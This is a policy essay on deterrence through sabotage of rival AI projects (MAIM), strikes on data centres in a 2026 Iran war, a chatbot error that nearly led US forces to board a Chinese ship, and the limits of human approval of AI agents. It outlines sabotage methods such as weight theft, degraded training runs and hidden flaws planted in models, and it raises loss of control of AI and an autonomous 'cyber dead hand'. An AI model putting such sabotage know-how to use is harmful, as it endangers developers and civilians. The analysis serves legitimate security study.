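Some strategists expect states to go after a rival's AI before it has directed a single drone, to stop it from becoming too powerful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time. A state that acted this early would not be responding to an attack, as it would be if it destroyed an AI commander after a drone had killed a sailor.

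Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the most likely route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of copies of an AI do AI research on their own and design their successors. If this made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival would be in danger either way, because the developer could dominate every other state if it kept control of the AI, and the AI itself might threaten them all if it didn't. They conclude that the rival would sabotage the project before it got that far, and that a developer who expects this has a reason not to start.

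The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But under MAIM, states threaten to strike first rather than to retaliate, as they do in nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

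### From espionage to missiles

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives an example of an escalation ladder with five levels:

1. Spying on an AI developer's messages, staff devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), secretly degrading its training or making its chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and deleting code.
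4. Physical attacks on those data centres or power plants.
5. Large attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, and they propose several ways to keep a dispute on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. States would explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for something worse. They would develop better cyberweapons to avoid needing missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Eventually an AI inspector might examine a site and report only whether it was creating a forbidden kind of model, without revealing any secrets.

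States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which might not respond to threats as a superpower would.

All this assumes that rivals can see each other's progress, that sabotage works, that the victim tolerates it, and that both sides know which attacks would go too far.

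### Seeing a rival's progress

Hendrycks and colleagues consider spying on AI companies fairly easy. They write that an undiscovered security flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most of them.

Interpreting what the spies find is harder. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts can also miss real progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American rivals, so watching for large data centres would have been a poor way to predict it.

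False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival begins a recursion in a given year, and that intelligence agencies would detect it 90 percent of the time but would also raise an alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance that a recursion is under way would be about 32 percent.

Inspections are supposed to reduce such errors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that this plan is circular. A rival accepts inspections because it fears sabotage, but nobody can credibly threaten to punish a violation that only inspections would reveal.

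Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and respond. The first reply is only partly convincing, because although governments would misread each other even without MAIM, a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a false alarm.

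The proposal is also in some tension with itself, because Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to defend their models against terrorists, but their deterrence depends on rival governments being able to get past those defences. A company could in principle keep out an amateur and still be open to a national spy agency, but calibrating its defences that precisely would be hard.

### How far sabotage sets a project back

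MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. Developers monitor training closely and can return to the last version saved before the damage. If an intruder corrupts a model on day 60 and the developer notices on day 80, the developer loses 20 days plus the time it takes to find the cause. Even Stuxnet, the malware that covertly damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis says he has not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in a tabletop exercise, though he admits his sample is small.

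Physical attacks have a similar problem if the targets are numerous. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of such attacks is not credible. Mazarr repeats this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

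Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI development is highly concentrated. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to hide underground easily. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. An attacker may also not need to destroy the computers, since knocking out some of the cooling units can take a data centre fully offline, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment.

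Both sides could be right at different times, because sabotage works best while a project depends on a few large sites, and a state that expects sabotage has a reason to spread its computers out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. States would then have lost the options short of missile strikes that were meant to prevent a war.

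### Whether the victim puts up with it

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and his RAND colleagues argued that a state loses much the same thing by halting its own AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little to lose by continuing.

Let V be the value of winning the race, and C the further harm of being sabotaged, beyond the loss of the project. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, racing is better than stopping whenever (1 − p)V is greater than pC. Even if sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, the threat of it deters racing only if C is more than a ninth of V. When winning means dominance over every other country, the loss of a few computers is far below that threshold. This simple calculation leaves out the danger of losing control of the AI, which makes stopping more attractive, and the fear that the rival will race anyway, which makes it less attractive.

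The saboteur could raise C by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI's essay describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an action fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the actor even if the action succeeds. Punishment is generally considered more likely to cause escalation.

In the essay's tabletop exercises, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Neither went to war over it, but both kept developing AI. This suggests that sabotage mild enough for the victim to tolerate may be too weak to achieve its purpose.

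Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also reject the idea that the saboteur is the aggressor. They argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotaging it is self-defence.

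That argument could leave each government convinced that the other had started the war, with one blaming the building of the AI and the other blaming its sabotage. The argument is legally weak, because training a model is very hard to fit into the International Court of Justice's idea of an armed attack. A missile that hits a data centre on another state's territory, however, would very probably be a use of force.

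Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These figures are personal guesses, but together they give only about a 25 percent chance of all three steps happening, even though each is more likely than not. They also imply about a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is the outcome most likely to lead to war.

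### Knowing where the line is

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the intelligence recursion a red line worth enforcing. They say disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation without human involvement.

But companies can approach this point gradually. Their models do a little more of the research each month, and no single month gives a rival an obvious reason to attack. MIRI's essay compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state takes what it wants in pieces too small to fight over. By the time a company has clearly passed the point, it may be too late for a rival to respond. Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields. He thinks this should calm leaders, because no single step would let one country dominate the others, but he warns that threatening war over such unclear conditions could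 produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. If talks fail to clarify the line, the victim would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had crossed one.

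The comparison is imperfect because an attacker who takes down a power grid does so deliberately and knows the act is extreme. A company that automates a few more research tasks may not realise that another government sees this as a threat to its survival. If that government responded with sabotage, it would be responding to inadvertent escalation. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own systems harder to disable, but a government that expected to be dominated might not trust the promise.

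### Enforcement, theft or preparation for attack

Suppose the cooling system of a large data centre fails while a company is training a new model there. Investigators find foreign code in the controllers and network records showing that somebody copied several large files a week earlier. The government's assessment software then has to classify the incident.

The sabotage could be enforcement by a rival that believes the project has crossed a line. It could be part of a theft, with the damage meant to slow the victim while the thief catches up. Or it could be the start of a military attack, especially if the data centre's power plant also supplies a nearby naval base. All three explanations fit the evidence, but the first calls for negotiation, the second for better security and the third for an alert to the armed forces.

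The software can recognise enforcement only if its designers have given it information about such a rule. There are hardly any past cases to learn from, and most similar events in its records will be espionage or ordinary crime.

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also recommend covert attacks that the victim could mistake for normal training problems. If the developer blames faulty chips, the attack has given no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage is enough to discourage dangerous projects. That may be true when a government is deciding whether to start a project, but it does not help a government that has already been attacked judge whether a missile strike will follow.

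Theft is also hard to separate from enforcement. The ladder puts stealing model weights on the same level as degrading a training run, but theft also gives the attacker a copy of the model. AI Frontiers notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get ahead.

Some signs would help show the attacker's purpose. A warning about a particular project, followed by damage to that project alone, suggests enforcement. Copied files without damage suggest theft. Simultaneous intrusions into air-defence networks, or ships leaving port, suggest a larger attack. But a state could use a complaint about AI as a pretext for war. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. The timing can also be misleading. If a data centre's cooling system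 fails during a crisis over Taiwan, the software may well classify the failure as preparation for an attack, even if the saboteur had been planning the sabotage for a year and cared only about the model.

### A model in training and an AI in command

A model in training commands no units, so destroying it leaves no drones without direction and no coast unwatched. The developer may be able to restore a saved version, and the government has weeks to find out what happened. The loss may matter enormously in two years, but it does not require a response within ten minutes. An attack on an AI commander can require one that quickly, like the attacks on military command networks that Acton worries about. An assessment system should therefore establish which kind of AI was hit before it estimates how serious the attack was.

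Outsiders may find it difficult to tell whether a data centre is used to train AI or to support military operations, since a single one can do both. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's commercial cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. A saboteur who cuts the power to stop a training run might also cut off an army's intelligence analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues want the sites of dangerous AI projects to stay vulnerable, but they also say it is increasingly essential for armed forces to integrate AI into command. These aims are compatible only if the dangerous projects and the military's AI systems are in separate places.

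Sabotage can also take effect long after it happens. Suppose an intruder hides a flaw in a model in March. The army installs the model in its command trucks in September, and the flaw appears in November, as the other state's ships approach the coast. The intruder wanted to delay a research project, but the owner sees its AI commander fail during a crisis. Delaney adds that a rival might only have to claim to have inserted malicious code, since the owner might then stop trusting its own models for sensitive work.

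An AI already in service may respond by itself. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes how a state could use such agents as a "cyber dead hand", which retaliates without human input if the state's leadership is destroyed or the country is cut off from the internet. A saboteur who disconnected several data centres to stop a training run could trigger it by mistake.

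### Data centres hit during the war with Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, commercial data centres became deliberate targets of air strikes, apparently for the first time. But there is no public case of a state openly bombing a data centre to stop an AI project.

In early March, Iranian strikes damaged three sites run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS said two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and a drone landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Banks, payment systems and delivery apps lost service. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities.

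Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out what role such centres played in supporting the enemy. Amazon said this was the only one of the three sites that Iran did not hit directly. The drone may have missed, or Iran may have presented an accident as a success.

Later claims are even harder to check. Iran reportedly hit an AWS site in Bahrain again on 1 April, a day after the Guards had threatened American technology companies (News On AIR, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026). The Guards said they had also struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai in response to the killing of Iranians (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). Dubai's government called this "fake news" (Ata and Hilotin, *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*). On 4 April the UAE said that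 debris from an interception had hit Oracle's building in Dubai (Torre News, 2026), but the debris does not show what the target was.

In July the Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. w.media reported in *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* that Amazon's public status page did not confirm the attack. The Guards had already claimed in April to have destroyed an Amazon facility in Bahrain, so at least one of the claims was probably exaggerated, unless they referred to different buildings. The digital-rights group SMEX cites reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Guards.

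The confirmed strikes support the view that data centres are easy to disable. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that Amazon's UAE region still could not reliably serve customers at the end of April, and that the damage permanently destroyed some customers' data. But the sites ran cloud services for many customers, and nobody has shown that the strikes delayed the training of an AI model. Kahn reports that it is also not known whether the strikes affected American military work.

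After the April strike, Bahrain's interior ministry blamed a fire on "Iranian aggression" but said only that it was at a company's facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. In July, Bahrain confirmed that it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not say what they had targeted or damaged (The Jerusalem Post). The legal publication Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment began an armed conflict with both Bahrain and the UAE, but it does not address whether either had a right of self-defence. The data centres were only one part of that bombardment, so it is hard to tell how either government would have responded if Iran had hit nothing else.

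Iran's justification also resembles the American argument about the oil platforms. Both countries said that a commercial site was helping the enemy's forces. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says a data centre that materially supports military work could be a lawful target in wartime, but that the public record does not show that the strikes were lawful.

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran had other reasons too, such as pressuring America's Gulf allies and using up their air-defence missiles. If so, a system that checked only for a military target inside the building would have missed much of Iran's purpose. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that such strikes can spread a conflict geographically. That could happen even in a war fought largely by machines, if one side's drones depend on a data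 centre in a third country.

### When a company owns the target

An attack on a company might cause less escalation than an attack on a government, because the state has lost nothing of its own and can leave the company to claim on its insurance. *Corporations in the Crosshairs* (Lin-Greenberg, Harris and Cebul, 2026) describes a wargame that tested how companies affect a crisis. The 29 experts who played it included business executives, retired generals and admirals, and former diplomats. They faced a renewed confrontation over Ukraine in 2030, with three teams playing the governments of Russia, Europe and the United States and a fourth playing commercial companies.

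Cyberattacks and physical attacks on the companies' assets triggered escalation, so private ownership does not reliably prevent an attack from causing conflict. Ownership may still make a difference, but a single simulation cannot show whether it does. Lin-Greenberg's drone wargames, by contrast, compared the same crisis with crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A similar test of ownership would need several teams to lose the same data centre, with the government owning it in some versions and a company in others.

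A company also has information that the government needs. Amazon can see which computers failed and who was using them, while an official outside the company may know only that a building is on fire. But the company has customers to reassure and may not want to reveal that it works for an army. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim that the Bahrain site supported military operations. Officials, and any software that advises them, could therefore have to judge the strike from the attacker's claims, without the owner confirming or denying them.

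Lin-Greenberg and colleagues conclude that governments and companies need reliable channels for sharing information in a crisis. They also warn that business leaders may put their commercial interests ahead of national ones. The most useful preparation for an attack on a data centre is probably to decide who will tell the government, within minutes, whether its armed forces depended on anything running there. Without that information, the government could mistake the loss of a shopping website for the loss of an AI commander, or the reverse.

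## The Chinese ship of 2026 and the limits of human approval

The war with Iran also led to a near miss with China. In the spring of 2026 an American analyst circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to board it. Shortly before the operation, officials rechecked the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

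The case of the Chinese ship is a good test of the usual remedy for machine error, which is to make a person approve any use of force. People made every decision about the ship, and several of them still failed to catch a false claim. The case applies to the loss of an AI commander only by analogy, because nobody attacked a machine.

### What CNN's sources described

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst asked an AI chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and gave the wrong answer. The analyst also used AI to format this answer as a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

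CNN relied on four unnamed people, all of whom described plans to intercept the ship. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two said armed personnel were preparing to board and two said military aircraft were in the air, but only one said both. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

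Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) soon dropped these distinctions and attributed both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The military may have lost similar distinctions when a chatbot's guess about cargo became a finding in an official report.

The remark about starting a war is one person's opinion. A boarding would have caused a serious dispute, but both governments would still have had to decide whether to fight.

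CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI and how the error came to light. The right remedy depends on these details. If the chatbot invented the nuclear components, someone needed to check its sources. If it misread an ambiguous intercept, a tired human analyst might have made the same mistake. If officials reopened the report by luck rather than because a procedure required it, the danger was greater than the outcome suggests.

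The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the intelligence, did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment either. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the story since. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts, one of whom warned of the risks of putting speed ahead of verification.

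Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they also wanted to know whether the military had kept other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting from the public.

### Where the checks failed

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives enough detail to follow the error from the chatbot to the boarding party.

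| Stage | Who could have caught the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst, by comparing the answer with the original intelligence | The analyst missed the error |
| AI turns the answer into a standard report | The analyst again | The report looked like any other |
| The report circulates | Anyone who reviewed it before release | No known check stopped it |
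| Officers prepare the boarding | The commanders | They treated the report as accurate |
| The boarding is about to begin | Officials who looked into the report | They found the error and stopped the operation |

The commanders had to decide whether nuclear components on a Chinese ship justified boarding it. They could have answered that question correctly and still been wrong to board, because they were assuming the components were on the ship. Officials found the error by checking where the claim about the cargo had come from.

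Adding more readers of the same report helps less than it seems. If each reader has a 10 percent chance of noticing an error, and they all judge independently, there is still about a 35 percent chance that ten readers will all miss it. A single official who catches 80 percent of such errors by checking the original intelligence would do better than all ten. Ten real readers would probably miss more than 35 percent of errors, since each can see that nobody before them objected.

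If the United States had boarded the ship and found ordinary goods, China would have seen a deliberate seizure of a harmless vessel. The United States would have had to explain that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and China would have had good reason to suspect an excuse. This would not clearly count as either inadvertent or accidental escalation, because American officers would have ordered the boarding on purpose but presumably would not have done so if they had known what was on board.

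CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. The senators' letter cites a strike in the Iranian city of Minab, where, according to Keating, American bombs hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system, not an AI fabrication, but an officer who approves a target without seeing how old the data is cannot catch that error either. Palantir has since changed its Maven software so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

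### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's information too much and to overlook problems it has not flagged. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both effects in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight, and gave some of them a computer that alerted them to problems and recommended what to do. The students knew that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

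Students using the computer, which was usually right, noticed only 59 percent of the problems it failed to report, while students without a computer noticed 97 percent. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

The students had nothing at stake, and a cockpit alarm is much simpler than a chatbot. Trained analysts might be more sceptical. But a chatbot, unlike an alarm, can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

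Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes two recent studies of chatbots. Researchers at Wharton found that users spend less and less time checking the results and rely on the AI even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence that supported their view. An analyst whose question revealed an existing suspicion of smuggling might have received an answer that fitted it.

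Keating considers the Chinese ship case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the commanders seem to have made a different mistake. Officials seem to have discovered that AI had helped produce the report only when they examined it closely. If the commanders did not know this either, they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format rather than a machine. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had also labelled the report as AI-assisted.

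Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers" who failed to question where their data came from or tell others how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing much less about where the data came from.

Officers can also trust digital information too little. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, was among the military leaders urging caution in AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that in August he praised AI for making new kinds of missions possible, but warned that hostile users of simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A commander who has learned to doubt everything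 on a screen might ignore a real warning.

### What the rules cover

Most rules on human control concern the moment when someone fires a weapon. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. It also requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Because the directive governs only weapons, it does not cover a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report.

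In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. A president could honour this agreement and still order a launch because software had wrongly reported an attack.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In November 2026, Castellanos-Jankiewicz examined a report that government experts had written for the convention's review conference, which was due to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The report covers human control before and during a weapon's deployment. He argues that this leaves a gap when jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, because only the instructions given before launch then matter for liability. He also objects that the report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these weapons.

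| Rule or proposal | Decision to use force | Assessment that precedes it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Weapons must allow appropriate human judgment | Does not cover separate intelligence software |
| US-China statement (2024) | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | No specific limit on AI in warning or analysis |
| Draft US defence bill (June 2026) | No AI in decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons | AI may choose nuclear targets |
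| Experts' report for Geneva (2026) | Human control before and during deployment | Relevant only through the general demand for human control |
| Pentagon's responsible AI principles | Personnel must use appropriate judgment | AI must be traceable and reliable, but there is no single standard for checking its output |

One American rule did address intelligence assessments. A framework accompanying National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed in 2024, barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. The rule might not have applied to the assessment of the ship, since a human analyst was involved, but a similar warning could have led the commanders to ask questions sooner. The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, a decision the three senators criticised.

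The senators want standards that keep every AI-generated error out of circulated intelligence. No organisation can guarantee that, any more than it can guarantee that its human analysts never make mistakes. A more realistic standard would specify who must check a claim, and against what, before anyone uses it to justify force.

The standard also needs people to enforce it. By February 2026, the office that the Pentagon put in charge of responsible AI in 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for this work, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

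### Whether AI agents make approval meaningless

Stricter approval rules would achieve little if the person approving no longer had anything important to decide. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that AI agents can put the approver in this position. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, focuses on agents built on language models, especially those that combine sensor data or manage a battle.

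She identifies four features that make these agents useful to armed forces and also take judgment away from people:

- **Initiative:** The agent decides which sensors to use and when it has enough evidence, without going back to the operator.
- **Interpretation:** It makes sense of conflicting information. For example, if radar shows a vehicle travelling at 45 mph and a camera shows 38 mph, the agent may conclude that both have detected the same vehicle.
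- **Pursuit of goals:** An officer can tell it to keep control of the air over an area, and it will set its own intermediate goals and change their order as events unfold.
- **Memory:** It can keep track of which sensors worked well in which conditions and rely on them more.

Each of these can hide a mistake from the person in charge. If the agent wrongly merges two vehicles into one, the officer sees a single vehicle and has no reason to ask about a second.

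In the case of the armoured truck, suppose the backup agent must find out whether the missile was the start of an offensive. It sends two drones to look at the other state's ships, sees them moving and decides it has enough evidence. It never looks at the barracks, where the soldiers are asleep. Everything on the officer's screen is accurate, but the agent has chosen what he sees, and that choice makes an offensive look likely.

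Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use agents for combining data or managing battles when lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future. She rejects a ban as unrealistic and looks for ways to reduce the risks instead.

Commanders have never seen all the evidence, because human staff also decide what to collect and what to leave out. But a commander can ask a staff officer what he left out, and the officer will usually remember. An agent could record every choice it made, but reading the record would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

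Davidovic's argument is also partly about the future. She acknowledges that no public evidence shows that Lattice, a battle-management system by the American company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core. But she points to the Pentagon's plans for such agents and to a $100 million prize for software that lets officers direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

The Chinese ship partly supports her argument. The analyst left the interpretation of the cargo to a chatbot, and the commanders based their plans on the result. But officials who went back to the evidence corrected it, so human judgment still worked when people had time and the original material. Her argument is strongest where an agent works too fast for anyone to recheck the evidence, or where the agent has decided which evidence to collect.

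### The best case for human approval

The most famous example in favour of human approval is from 1983, when Soviet satellites gave a false alarm of a missile attack and Stanislav Petrov decided not to report it to his superiors as real. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than a handful of missiles, and that ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites, had not confirmed the launch.

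People can also question whether an action is worth the harm it would cause, as Donald Trump did before he cancelled the 2019 strike on Iran. If a machine had been allowed to order the boarding of the Chinese ship as soon as a report met certain criteria, officials might have had no time to look again.

A person can be less accurate than the software and still be useful, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose software wrongly reports an attack in 5 percent of crises, and an officer with separate evidence would wrongly believe such a report 20 percent of the time. If both have to agree before anyone retaliates, the chance of a mistaken retaliation falls to 1 percent. But if the officer sees only the software's summary and believes 90 percent of false reports, the chance is still 4.5 percent.

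Petrov's decision is a single case and weak evidence of how officers usually behave. A colleague might have passed the warning on. Petrov also faced little of the pressure that comes with using a system constantly. An officer who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a month may find it much harder to reject the next one. Keating cites the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which reported that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

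Human approval has drawbacks even when it works well. An officer who takes ten minutes to reject a false alarm may take just as long to accept a true one, and some officers will reject true warnings. These problems matter most for a commander facing incoming missiles, and much less for one deciding whether to retaliate for a destroyed truck.

### What approval needs in order to work

The person who approves an action needs enough time, evidence that does not depend on the software, a clear view of what is uncertain, and the authority to refuse.

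The Americans had time to decide what to do about the Chinese ship. A cargo ship travelling at 28 km/h covers less than 170 km in six hours, so a short delay would probably not have let it escape. In RAND's game of "thinking machines", by contrast, the designers worried about conflicts that moved at machine speed. Even a slow conflict can leave little time for each decision if there are many. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Ten teams reviewing those targets around the clock that day would each have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners can review targets before a war, but the information then has longer to go out of date.

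A source is independent only if it relies on neither the software nor the original evidence. Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's summary would not reveal that the summary had left something out. For the ship, an official could have read the manifest, asked a port authority what the ship had loaded, or looked for a separate intelligence source. For the truck, the officer could call another headquarters to ask whether it was under attack too. If everything looks normal there, an offensive is less likely, whatever the backup software has concluded. A phone call is quick and easy, but it works only if the attack has not cut the line.

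Officers also need to see how uncertain a claim is, which a standard report can make harder. A useful report would mark which statements came from AI, link them to the original evidence and give the most likely alternative explanation. It should also state how common the suspected event is. Suppose 1 in 100 ships that analysts investigate for nuclear smuggling is carrying nuclear components, and a chatbot correctly classifies 99 percent of nuclear cargoes and 99 percent of other cargoes. When it reports nuclear components, it will be right only half the time, which an officer who hears "99 percent accurate" would probably not guess.

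An officer's authority to refuse a recommendation depends partly on career incentives. He can blame the software if he approves a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, but if he rejects one that turns out to be right, he will have to explain why he overruled it. Approving is therefore safer for him even when he has doubts. The officials who stopped the boarding evidently had enough authority to do so with aircraft already in the air, but many junior officers would not.

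Armed forces could measure whether human approval works by inserting false reports into exercises and counting how often officers reject them. The test should also include true reports, since an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If officers approve nearly every false report, requiring human approval mainly determines who takes the blame afterwards.

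## Agreements that fix thresholds in advance

An officer who must approve a response to the loss of a machine may have only minutes to decide how serious the loss is. Two governments could settle part of that question years earlier by agreeing which attacks they will treat as minor and what each will do after one. No known agreement does this for attacks on AI systems. The closest model is a 1972 naval agreement, which was written for crewed ships and aircraft and so applies to AI commanders only by analogy.

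### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews often bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and practised attacks on them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Soviet Union did not accept until 1970. Naval staffs then kept the talks out of politics and finished them in two nine-day sessions, Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

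The two countries signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Each promised that its ships and aircraft would:

- follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and stay well clear of the other side's ships and formations
- keep a safe distance when watching the other side
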